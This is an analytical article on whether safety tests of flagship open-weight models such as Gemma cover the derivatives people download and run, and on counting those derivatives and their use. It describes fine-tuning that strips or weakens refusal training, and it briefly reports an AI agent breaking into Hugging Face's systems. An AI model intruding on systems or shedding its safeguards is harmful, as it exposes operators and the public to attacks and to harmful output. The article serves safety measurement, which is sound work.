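# How far safety testing of open AI models reaches the fine-tunes, merges and quantizations people run

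## Flagship models, their derivatives and what counts as scrutiny

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights are public. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a language model, that a model learns in training and uses to process its input. Training a general-purpose model from scratch costs more than many companies, universities and even states can afford, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most people who want an open model therefore start from a large developer's official release, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or one of Mistral's models. Safety researchers mostly study these flagship models, but users also download the far more numerous models that other people have made from them.

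Developers train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but answers questions unreliably. Chat training then adjusts the same weights on sample conversations and ratings of answers, so that the model follows instructions. At this stage, developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon.

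Refusal of this kind is a tendency in the model's weights, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A company that serves a model over the internet can add filters that block harmful requests and replies, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can trivially switch such filters off. That leaves only the protection in the weights, which people change when they make new models from existing ones.

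### Four ways to make a derivative

A derivative is any model made by altering or converting another model's weights, and its parent is the model it was directly made from. Many papers call the parent the "base model", which is confusing because that phrase can also mean a model before chat training.

Fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new data, usually to improve it at one task or give it a certain style. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the new file is as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model then uses W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers for a matrix of 16.8 million.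 The maker can publish the adapter alone or fold it into the parent and publish a full copy. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommend that beginners publish the adapter and record the exact parent version. Testers also need that record, because an adapter does nothing by itself and has to be loaded on the right parent.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. The simplest method is a weighted average, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, which requires models of the same architecture and works best when they descend from the same base model. Averaging needs no training run or data, so people can produce merges quickly and find out afterwards how they behave.

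Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and the resulting model is also called a quantization. This rounds the weights, changing most of them slightly. Google's Gemma 4 12B has just under 12 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 24 gigabytes, more memory than many laptops have free, but at a little over 4 bits each they take up about 7.

Repackaging converts someone else's model into a format ready for local use, such as GGUF, which the program llama.cpp uses, or MLX, which suits Apple's chips. Repackagers usually quantize the model in the same step. For example, LM Studio, which makes a desktop application for running models, publishes *gemma-4-12B-it-MLX-6bit*, a 6-bit copy of Google's chat model. LM Studio states in a disclaimer that it is not the model's creator, originator or owner.

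Most of this exchange happens on hubs, public sites that host models for download, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Uploaders there can name a model's parent, and the site's *Model Cards* documentation lists the relations it recognises: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized. Another hub, OpenCSG, lists the same categories on its *Model Tree* page. Neither hub has a category for repackaging. Derivatives can have derivatives too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) drew family trees from Hugging Face's records and found lines of descent several generations long, such as one starting from IBM's Granite 3.1.

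### Five levels of scrutiny

"Checked" can mean very different things on a hub. The five levels below are in rough order of how much each can reveal about a model's behaviour.

1. A malware scan of the files. Some weight formats can hold program code alongside the numbers. One of them is pickle, the default for the machine-learning library PyTorch, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code. The site scans every file at each upload, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A further scanner from the security company JFrog parses any code it finds, because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes, code inside a weights file is not always malicious. None of these scanners puts a question to the model, so a model that carries out every harmful request can pass as clean.

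2. A description of risks on the model card, the page published with a model. Hugging Face asks uploaders to cover intended uses, limitations, biases and evaluation results. This is the maker's word, and it can rest on measurement, on guesswork or on a template. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to get shorter and more standardised from parent to fine-tune, with more automatically generated text. Where a card reports a safety test, the test counts at its own level below.

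3. An automated safety benchmark. Testers send a fixed set of prompts to the model, and a program, often another language model, grades the replies. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, groups its prompts by hazard, among them chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The main result is a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out. A model that declined everything would score a perfect zero, so a careful tester also measures over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve that no model has processed, which stops developers from training on them. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), researchers ran reserve prompts against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, inside secure hardware.

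4. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming. People or AI agents search for inputs that get past the model's refusals, and adjust their attempts as they go. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), researchers red-teamed four generations of Google's Gemma and found that safety had slipped in the third. With open weights a tester can go further and fine-tune the model, to see how easily its safeguards come off. Casper and colleagues consider such tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks of an open release. They show what somebody could make from a model, which is a different matter from how one existing derivative behaves.

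5. Study of the model's internals. Researchers look inside the network for the weights and signals that produce a behaviour, for instance the pattern of activity that comes before a refusal. In principle this can expose a tendency that no test prompt has triggered. It is slow, specialised work.

Below, "tested" means the third level or above unless stated otherwise. Scrutiny at a higher level does not imply scrutiny at the lower ones. For example, a model that experts have red-teamed for weeks can still reach a user in an infected file. A clean file also does not mean that anyone has tested the model with harmful questions.

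### From Google's release to a file on a laptop

A check at any of these levels applies to one specific set of weights. One line of models on Hugging Face, starting with Gemma 4 12B, shows the difficulty this creates.

Google DeepMind released the model in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned chat version, whose name ends in "-it". Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B* card, which covers the whole Gemma 4 family, lists automated and human evaluations for content such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Google's testers ran them with safety filters off, which is the right setting for weights that people will run at home. They report "minimal policy violations" at every model size and few unjustified refusals, but give no rates. This testing reaches at least level three. The human evaluations may reach level four, though it is hard to judge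 from the card how much the evaluators pushed the model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that Gemma goes through the same safety evaluations as the closed Gemini models and that the developers commit to monitoring downstream use. They can hardly monitor all of it, because open-weight models generally escape central monitoring, as Casper and colleagues observe.

A hobbyist called yuxinlu1 then fine-tuned the chat version to write Python. The training data were worked solutions from two other AI models, Composer 2.5 and Fable 5, and yuxinlu1 kept only those whose code passed its tests. Another user, The-JDdev, offers what appears to be a copy of the result under the name *gemma-4-12B-coder-fable5-composer2.5-v1-GGUF*. The model card warns that the training data contained "no safety hedging", that the model therefore refuses less than its parent, and that users should add their own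 guardrails.

That warning is useful, and it is level two. The maker seems to have inferred the model's behaviour from its training data, and gives no harmful compliance rate. The card's one benchmark result measures tool use and belongs to the next version of the model. Readers therefore can't tell from the card how many more harmful requests this model carries out than Google's model does. Google's own results don't show this either, because they describe the weights before the fine-tuning.

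The next step is quantization. The card lists five files, from 4.5 to 11.8 gigabytes, and recommends one of just under 7, which an ordinary laptop with enough memory can run. It describes the 6-bit version as "near-lossless" and the 8-bit version as "basically full quality", but these descriptions refer to general quality. None of the five files comes with a safety measurement, although each is, strictly speaking, a separate model with its own rounding errors. The malware scan is the only check a user can count on for the exact file they run.

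lionfk26 lists *charlesgpt* as a further fine-tune of yuxinlu1's quantized files, though its card is empty and it may contain no usable weights. The family tree on its page records yuxinlu1's files as a quantization of Google's chat model, probably because yuxinlu1 named that model as the parent and the site inferred the relation from the file format. The tree omits the fine-tuning step that weakened the refusals, so a reader who relied on it would think the files were just a compressed copy of Google's model.

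LM Studio's 6-bit copy and the coding model both have "gemma-4-12B" in their names and run on a laptop, but Google's safety results probably describe the copy, whose weights were only rounded, much better than the coding model. Carry-over is the degree to which a parent model's result still holds for a derivative. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that there is very little carry-over, because developers evaluate one specific artifact, other people then alter it, and no mechanism exists for evaluating the altered versions before use. The experiments they cite all involve fine-tuning, in most cases by researchers who set out to strip the safeguards. These experiments are good reason to distrust a parent's result for a fine-tune of unknown content, but they are much weaker evidence about quantized copies, which Toh and Jain include in their conclusion.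 Carry-over has to be measured separately for each kind of change.

### The "many eyes" claim

Supporters of open release respond to safety concerns with the general argument that openness lets more people look for flaws. An open letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, whose signatories include Google, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, compares open weights to open-source software. It argues that transparency made software more secure than secrecy did, and that open weights likewise let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) contains a similar argument, citing scholars who hold that flaws in open systems surface sooner and that outside review makes evaluations more credible.

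This is correct as a claim about access. Outsiders can benchmark and red-team a closed model only as long as its owner lets them, and they can rarely study its internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier.

The comparison with software is weaker in two ways. First, a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights, so someone has to test each model or examine its internals. Second, when maintainers fix a bug in a software library, the programs that rely on it can pick up the fix with their next update. A derivative model is a separate copy, so it stays the same until its maker changes it and its users download it again.

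The coding model above had a small fault of this kind. Google's original configuration file for Gemma 4 gave half the true context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Makers of derivatives copied the wrong number into their own files, where it remained after Google had corrected the original. A community member spotted it in the coding model, and the maker patched the files and asked users to download them again. So someone other than the maker did find a flaw in a hobbyist's derivative, but it was a wrong number in a readable settings field, and anyone who gave the model a long document could have run into it. A higher rate of compliance with harmful requests is much harder to notice, because someone who only asks for Python will never see it.

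Microsoft and the other signatories concede that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but they do not ask whether the broad community examines those versions too. The cases of outside scrutiny described so far, DeepSeek R1 and the four generations of Gemma, all concern flagship models. Testing flagship models would be enough if people mostly ran them unaltered, or if the results carried over reliably to the derivatives people run. Otherwise, someone would have to test the derivatives directly. Whether outside scrutiny is enough therefore depends on its coverage, the share of models, or of model use, for which a relevant safety test exists.

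## Counting derivatives and tracing their parents

A researcher needs to know how many derivatives exist to calculate coverage, and each one's parent to judge carry-over. Hugging Face alone hosts more than three million public models, according to company figures reported in 凤凰网科技's news story *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That is too many to sort by hand, so a census starts from what uploaders have declared.

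### Building family trees from declared parents

Each model on Hugging Face has a metadata record that a program can download. It holds the model's name, upload date, licence, download count and a list of tags. If the uploader has declared a parent, one tag gives the parent's name and the type of relation. For a fine-tune, this tag begins with "base_model:finetune:". Researchers collect all the records, link each derivative to its declared parent, and follow the links back to a model with no declared parent, the root of the family tree. They then correct wrong links and add missing ones.

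Laufer and colleagues carried out the first three steps for 1.86 million models, extending an earlier "atlas" of 1.1 million by Horwitz and colleagues. Hugging Face returns at most 1,000 model records at a time, so they paged through the full list and then requested each model card separately. The records took up about 500 megabytes, or 10 gigabytes with the cards. An ordinary laptop can therefore store the records and cards for the whole site, though not the models themselves.

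Most of the trees are broad and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct derivatives, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. Only two of those fine-tunes had derivatives of their own. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, but only 40,922 chains of two such links. Since every chain ends in a different model, about four fifths of fine-tunes are direct children of a root. A few lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. Merges are rare, but they have two or more parents, so they turn a family tree into a network.

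These figures probably understate the real depth. If someone fine-tunes a derivative and names no parent, the new model appears as a root, and its own derivatives seem to be one step from an original release when they are three or more steps away.

### Changes in licence and documentation

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found a different licence in 15% of cases, or about 48,000. Most changes went from restrictive terms to permissive ones. The Gemma licence in their data required anyone who distributed a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibited uses such as sexual chatbots. When makers of Gemma derivatives declared another licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. A permissive licence on a derivative's page is therefore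 weak evidence that its ancestors had no use restrictions.

Model cards shrink by about half on average from parent to derivative, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software wrote it. Such a card may record the training settings correctly, but it can't describe changes the software did not make.

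### A few parents have most of the fine-tunes

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tunes of 4,121 parent models and found that 52 of the parents, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of the fine-tunes. This is encouraging for testers, because testing those 52 well would give most of the fine-tunes a tested parent. The benefit depends on how well a parent's test results hold for its fine-tunes.

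The same researchers tried to predict how many fine-tunes a new release will attract. They adapted a formula for the growth of citations to scientific papers:

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon fine-tunes appear, σ how long people go on making them, and λ the eventual total, which is e^λ − 1. A small error in λ changes that total a lot, since a λ of 7 gives about 1,100 fine-tunes and a λ of 9 about 8,100. The curve fitted most models reasonably well, but for a minority it gave values of λ reaching 100,000 or more, which would mean a total with over 40,000 digits. The formula may help to spot a popular parent early, but its long-range totals need a plausibility check.

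### Why counts for the same family differ

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. It puts Qwen's count at 2.6 times Meta's, which makes Meta's about 58,000. The same month, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives for Qwen in an emailed statement that Fortune (2026) reported.

A difference in dates can't explain the gap between the two Qwen figures. According to the August report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. Even at the higher rate, growing from 151,448 to 300,000 would take nearly two years.

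A difference in definition is more likely. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. Such a tag may be only a keyword, so the larger count can include models that declare no Qwen parent. If the broad count grew at the same rate as the narrow one, it would have been near 270,000 by August. Alibaba may also have included other hubs, such as ModelScope. An article from the trade-promotion body CCPIT suggests this, because it gives Alibaba's total alongside a count of 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone".

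Hugging Face's narrow counts are at least consistent with one another. At the reported daily rate, growth from 113,000 to 151,448 takes six to seven months, which fits if the spring figure came from data collected around the new year. 凤凰网科技 reports that the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, when Reynolds (2026) took stock again in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. That count fits the same rate.

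Researchers also disagree about which derivatives to count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) starts from about 1,500 prominent language models and identifies their derivatives by declared parent. It counts only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads, a threshold that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes as a sign of a meaningful fine-tune. It also excludes GGUF and MLX copies, because people upload so many of these for small, popular models that they would inflate the number of fine-tunes. By this method, Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

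The second filter matters more each month. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the August report, reports that the number of model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) grew by 21.5% in seven months, while the number declaring the GGUF library grew by 464%. Lambert and Brand's exclusion suits their question of whose models developers build on, but in a study of safety coverage it would remove many of the files that people run on their own computers. Counting quantized copies together with fine-tunes would also mislead, since one fine-tune can have dozens of quantized copies that behave much the same. It is better to report each type of relation separately.

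Anyone counting derivatives also has to decide whether to credit each one to its direct parent or to the root of its tree. In the August report, Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives. Many of those copies come from Qwen. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the result counts toward Unsloth by direct parent but toward Qwen by root. Counting by root is better for working out which developer's safety tests might apply, provided every link between the derivative and the root is correct.

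### Finding errors in the records

Undeclared parents are probably the largest problem, though also the hardest to measure. About 613,000 models, a third of those in the census by Laufer and colleagues, had no model card. Uploaders normally declare the parent in a block of settings at the top of the card, so most of these models do not appear in any family tree. They may include derivatives, original models and failed uploads.

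Searching model names can fill some of the gaps. Bhandari and colleagues searched names as well as tags, and still expected to miss some fine-tunes because makers label them inconsistently. Name searches can also point to the wrong parent. The Gemma coding model described earlier has "fable5" and "composer2.5" in its name, but it contains no weights from either.

Relation types can also be wrong. Hugging Face records the same coding model as a quantization, so a census that relied on the tag would count it among the models for which Google's safety results are most likely to hold. One check is to flag any model tagged as a quantization whose card mentions training data.

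Duplicates and empty uploads inflate the count. Identical weight files have matching checksums (short codes computed from their contents), so comparing checksums catches exact copies, as The-JDdev's may be, but not a copy that someone has quantized again with other settings. A program can find empty uploads by looking for repositories whose weight files are missing or far too small for the declared parent. Requiring a minimum number of downloads removes many of these, but Lambert and Brand found that spam still distorted their June 2024 figures after they had set a minimum.

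Automated uploading may add to the problem. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure covers datasets and applications as well as models, and an agent can upload a good fine-tune.

Automatic checks will miss some errors, so a census should include an error rate. To estimate it, the researcher can draw 200 models at random, read their cards and files, and correct the records by hand. If 20 have a wrong or missing parent, the error rate for the whole collection is about 10%, plus or minus four percentage points. A separate sample for each type of relation is useful because the records for fine-tunes and quantized copies are likely to have different kinds of errors.

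### Inferring a parent from the weights

When the records are missing or doubtful, researchers can often identify the parent from the weights. Developers start pre-training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A researcher can therefore test a candidate parent by subtracting its weights from the derivative's, matrix by matrix, and checking whether the difference is small.

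The difference can also reveal how someone made the derivative:

- After simple rounding to fewer bits, no weight differs from the parent's by more than half the gap between neighbouring permitted values.
- A LoRA adapter folded into the parent leaves a difference of BA. With r = 16, every row of that difference is a combination of the same 16 rows, apart from small rounding errors. Full fine-tuning has no such limit.
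- For a merge by weighted average, some value of α makes αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ almost equal to the derivative's weights. The researcher finds the best α for each pair of candidate parents and checks how much of the difference remains.

Two fine-tunes of the same parent are close to each other, so closeness alone does not prove that one model descends directly from another. If their training changed the parent in unrelated directions, the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the parent. The parent is then nearer to each of them than they are to each other, so a program can join models into a tree by their shortest links.

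Distance also doesn't show which model is the parent, since A is as far from B as B is from A. Upload dates help, but Hugging Face gives every model from before March 2022 the same date, and a re-uploaded copy gets a new one. Earlier research that Laufer and colleagues cite found that models with larger weights overall tended to sit higher in the family tree. This is only a tendency, so it can support a date but should not overrule a well-documented model card. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes of one parent have more metadata in common with each other than with the parent, so similar metadata is a poor guide to which model came first.

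The main obstacle is the amount of data. Comparing a 12-billion-parameter model with one candidate means handling about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits, and a hub has thousands of candidates. The researcher can narrow them down using the small configuration files, which list the number of layers and the size of each matrix, then download only a few matrices from each remaining candidate. Before relying on the results, they should test the method on derivatives with known parents and count how often it picks the right one. The test should include heavily trained fine-tunes and merges of merges, where the traces of a parent are faintest.

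## Finding out which models people download and run

A census counts a model that nobody has opened the same as one on a million laptops. Researchers need other data to weight models by use. These data are always incomplete because an open-weight model runs on its user's own machine and usually sends no usage data to anyone. Most studies rely on downloads from Hugging Face. The site publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days and keeps the full history in its internal logs.

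### Rules for counting a download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used those logs to track weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. Their results depend heavily on four decisions about what to count.

They count at most one download per user, per model, per day. A script that fetches the same model 500 times in one day adds one download, but running it every day for a year adds 365.

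They exclude models with fewer than 200 total downloads, reasoning that hardly anyone but the maker uses them. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

For most rankings they also apply a one-year window, counting a download only if the model appeared on the site less than a year earlier. Without the window, models from before 2023 take a very large share of downloads, often because old software keeps loading them. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download Meta's small OPT-125M model, although almost nobody uses it. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* compares the one-year window with two alternatives. With no window, old models take up much of the share in later years, while a six-month window shows the same trends as the one-year window,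 but more sharply.

The window is based on when a model's page was created, which can differ from when the model was released. The ten most downloaded models dated between August 2024 and August 2025 include two re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022.

The fourth decision is whether to credit a download to the derivative or to its parent. Longpre and colleagues do both, depending on the question. To credit the parent, they follow the declared links back to a root model, taking the first parent listed when a merge has several. A model that declares no parent keeps its own downloads, so some derivatives are counted as originals. LM Studio's community account, which mainly republishes other people's models, still appears as a developer in their chart of root-credited downloads.

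Neither option suits a study of safety testing very well. Suppose a developer's chat model has 1,000 downloads and a repackager's quantized copy has 3,000. A hobbyist's fine-tune of the same chat model has 200, and a quantized copy of that fine-tune has 1,800. Crediting the root model gives the developer all 6,000 downloads, including 2,000 from people who run weights the developer never tested. If each file keeps only its own downloads, the fine-tune looks almost unused. A third rule is to credit each download to the last model in the line that somebody trained or merged, passing over copies that only changed the format or the number of bits.

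| Model | Credit to the file itself | Credit to the root | Credit to the last training or merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat model | 1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Quantized copy of the chat model | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Quantized copy of the fine-tune | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |

The last column separates the two sets of trained behaviour in the models people run. It doesn't show any change that quantization itself causes, so the researcher should also keep the file-level counts.

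Counting rules can greatly change a result. Longpre and colleagues give Chinese organisations 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard that accompanies the same research, also with a one-year window, and found that Chinese models made up over 45% of downloads in 2025. The dashboard has only the public counts, which include repeated downloads by the same user, and the two periods differ. It may also matter whether a download is credited to a model's uploader or its original developer, because LM Studio's copies of Qwen models count as "international/online" if the uploader gets the credit.

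### The share that goes to repackagers and other derivatives

Among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, LM Studio's account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, the largest share of any developer and more than the official accounts of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. The top ten also included two other repackagers, comfy (5.4%), which prepares files for the image program ComfyUI, and mlx-community (2.6%), which converts models for Apple's chips. Longpre and colleagues put the three accounts' combined share at over 22%, and the figures in their ranking add up to 24.4%.

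These are shares of downloads of all models, including image generators. LM Studio's account mostly publishes language models, so its share of language-model downloads must be higher.

None of LM Studio's files is among the ten most downloaded models of that year, and the tenth has 0.8% of downloads, so the account's 16.4% must be spread over at least 20 files, probably hundreds. The ten do include 4-bit copies of two small chat models, a Llama and a Qwen, in a format called MLC. Software for this format can run a model in a web browser, so some of these downloads probably came from people who had only opened a web page.

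Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to read the documentation of 2,875 popular models to find out how they were made. Quantized models accounted for 1.1% of downloads in this sample in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The share for merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, while the share for models made with LoRA and similar methods rose to 8.8%. The figure for quantization is probably too low for the site as a whole, because the sample includes only models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. A repackager with hundreds of moderately popular files can have many total downloads even if none of the files qualifies.

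The researchers also charted how the models in the sample descend from one another. According to the chart's caption, the first step from the original was supervised fine-tuning for 21% of downloads, continued pre-training for 16% and quantization for 4%. The caption lists a further 7% for models with two or more rounds of derivation, but its shares for the second round alone add up to 16% (7% for more pre-training, 5% for LoRA-style methods and 4% for fine-tuning). The separate 7% probably covers models with more than two rounds, in which case about 23% of downloads go to models at least two steps from the original.

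In the revised version of the chart, this last group is labelled 3.5%, while the caption still gives 7%. The labels add up to 100% across both columns, although each column should add up to 100% by itself, so each label is half of what it should be. Doubling the labels gives the 7% in the caption and also reproduces the second-round shares. It does not correct the first-round figures, since it gives 29% for supervised fine-tuning and 32% for pre-training, so those two are best left out of any calculation.

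All of these shares include work by the original developers. For example, Alibaba's chat version of its own pre-trained Qwen model counts as a derivative in the chart, though it is a flagship model that Alibaba may well have tested. The repackagers' 22% is better evidence about outsiders' derivatives because it is based on who uploaded the file.

In the annotated sample, models published by companies fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models published by individual users rose from 17% to 39%.

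### How concentrated downloads are

According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, the top 200 models, or 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues report the same 49.6% share for their annotated sample of 2,875 models. They built that sample by taking the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The weekly lists have 53,000 entries in total, but the sample is much smaller because many models appear on more than one list.

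The spring report appears to have misstated "top 200 in each week" as "top 200". All four of its authors also co-wrote the paper, and it takes several other figures from the paper. The paper's version must be the right one, since it includes the method. Almost any model among the 200 most downloaded of all time will have reached the top 200 in at least one week, so nearly all of those 200 are among the 2,875 and together they must account for less than 49.6%. To cover the full 49.6%, a tester would have to test all 2,875 models, which is more than 14 times as many as 200.

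Hugging Face's August 2026 report describes downloads as much more concentrated. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the 2.96 million model repositories (about 44,000) have 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200.

A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, and people are very unlikely to have deleted 400,000 fairly popular models in a year. The two counts must use different definitions, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend.

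The totals differ even more. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the August report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That is over 7 million a day, and about 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted across the whole site in five years. The August report's figure evidently includes repeated requests from the same machines.

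This model turns text into a list of numbers that a search program can compare with others. Such embedding models can't write an answer, so they can't carry out a harmful request. They are also small, which explains much of the August report's finding that models under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size. Lambert and Brand leave out embedding models. In their data, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have the largest share of downloads, 33.8%, and those under 1 billion have perhaps a tenth.

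Safety coverage calculations should also exclude models that don't generate text. In the annotated sample, models that generate text accounted for only 20.3% of downloads in 2025. Keeping the rest in the denominator would make coverage look low, because harmful-request benchmarks only test models that can reply.

### Why downloads differ from use

Interconnects explains that the public download counter registers any web request for a model's files, and calls it "a very noisy metric". The counter's errors favour some models over others.

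Automated software inflates the download counts of small models. Programmers often set up tests that run each time someone changes code. Each run may download a model, and programmers choose a small one because it loads quickly. Lambert and Brand suspect that these tests also inflate the counts of models with unusual architectures, since one small model can stand in for every other model of its type. They removed abnormal spikes from the main developers' daily counts up to July 2025, but this method doesn't remove steady automated traffic.

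Download counts favor old models most. Of the 25 most downloaded models in the August report, none dates from 2026 and 13 date from 2022, according to The AI Wire. Some of the 13 may be older, because Hugging Face's oldest models share a single date.

Stored copies have the opposite effect, because a copy may add only one download however much it is used. A company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and answer thousands of customers a day with it. Cloud providers also store popular models for their clients. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems this year, the staff analysed the attack code with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Large models are the most likely to run on shared servers, so download counts probably understate their use the most.

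People also download models outside Hugging Face. Chinese users can get them from ModelScope, and some programs have their own model libraries. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads for Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion in 2026. Downloads from other sources may partly explain the difference, and the two figures may also cover different periods.

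Finally, the logs that Longpre and colleagues used cover only models that were public when they collected the data. The study therefore omits the whole download history of any model that its maker or the site had removed by then, even though copies on people's computers still work. A removed model may be one that safety researchers particularly want to know about.

Likes are no substitute for download counts, since only one model is in the top 25 by both measures. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected nearly 19,000 likes in under three months, 凤凰网 reports, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 5,156. Likes may show which new models people are curious about, but that interest fades quickly. Hugging Face's spring report cites research that found people engage with a new model for about six weeks on average, so safety results that arrive three months after release will miss most of that engagement.

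### Evidence from running models

Other sources come closer to actual use, each for one group of users.

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to models hosted by other companies and records how many tokens (small pieces of text) each model handles. Token counts measure use, so automated downloads and stored copies don't distort them. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet Meta's Llama models were still second in total downloads in March 2026, with 476 million. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of tokens within about a month of its release, without a comparable rise in downloads.

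Lambert and Brand conclude that downloads and other usage data are strongly correlated. The correlation holds for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but it can fail badly for a single developer, as the Llama and Xiaomi figures show. Llama's zero may mean only that it ranked below the top ten, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on just the ten most used open models of each month.

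OpenRouter is a poor source of data on derivatives. Hosting companies mostly offer official releases, since each extra model takes up expensive hardware and a hobbyist's fine-tune will rarely attract enough customers. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a general measure of use because it has a limited range of models and customers, and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get as a service elsewhere. OpenRouter also has no data on what people run at home.

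Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models on a personal computer or server, covers some of that gap. Its online library shows how many times users have downloaded each model. Hugging Face's counts miss these downloads because the files come from Ollama's own servers. A model's page usually combines several sizes and quantizations under one total, so the total doesn't show which file people chose. Most will have taken the default, which is typically a 4-bit version. Like other download counts, the total is inflated by servers that fetch the model each time they restart, and it counts a user who tries a model once the same as one who runs it every day.

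LM Studio works differently, as its application downloads models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's figures therefore already include much of its users' activity, and lmstudio-community's 16.4% share is indirect evidence of local use. That evidence is only approximate, because people using other programs can download the same files and LM Studio users can choose files from other repackagers. traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, an automatic summary of a Hugging Face post, ranks Qwen first and Gemma second in local inference but gives no numbers to compare with downloads.

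Internet-wide scans can show which models people have installed. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners open it to the internet without a password, and anyone can then request a list of the installed models with each one's name, size, quantization level and checksum. A second request lists the models in memory at that moment. A researcher can collect these lists from thousands of addresses to count how many machines hold a given derivative. The checksum identifies an exact copy even if its owner has renamed it.

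Such a scan finds only servers whose owners left them open to the internet, so the sample is not random. Many will be rented cloud machines or old experiments, and laptops behind home routers never appear. Some machines change address and get counted twice, and others are decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. A scan is best for comparing models on the same kind of server, for instance the ratio of fine-tunes to plain quantized copies. Researchers should collect only the list of models, since sending prompts would mean using a stranger's computer without permission.

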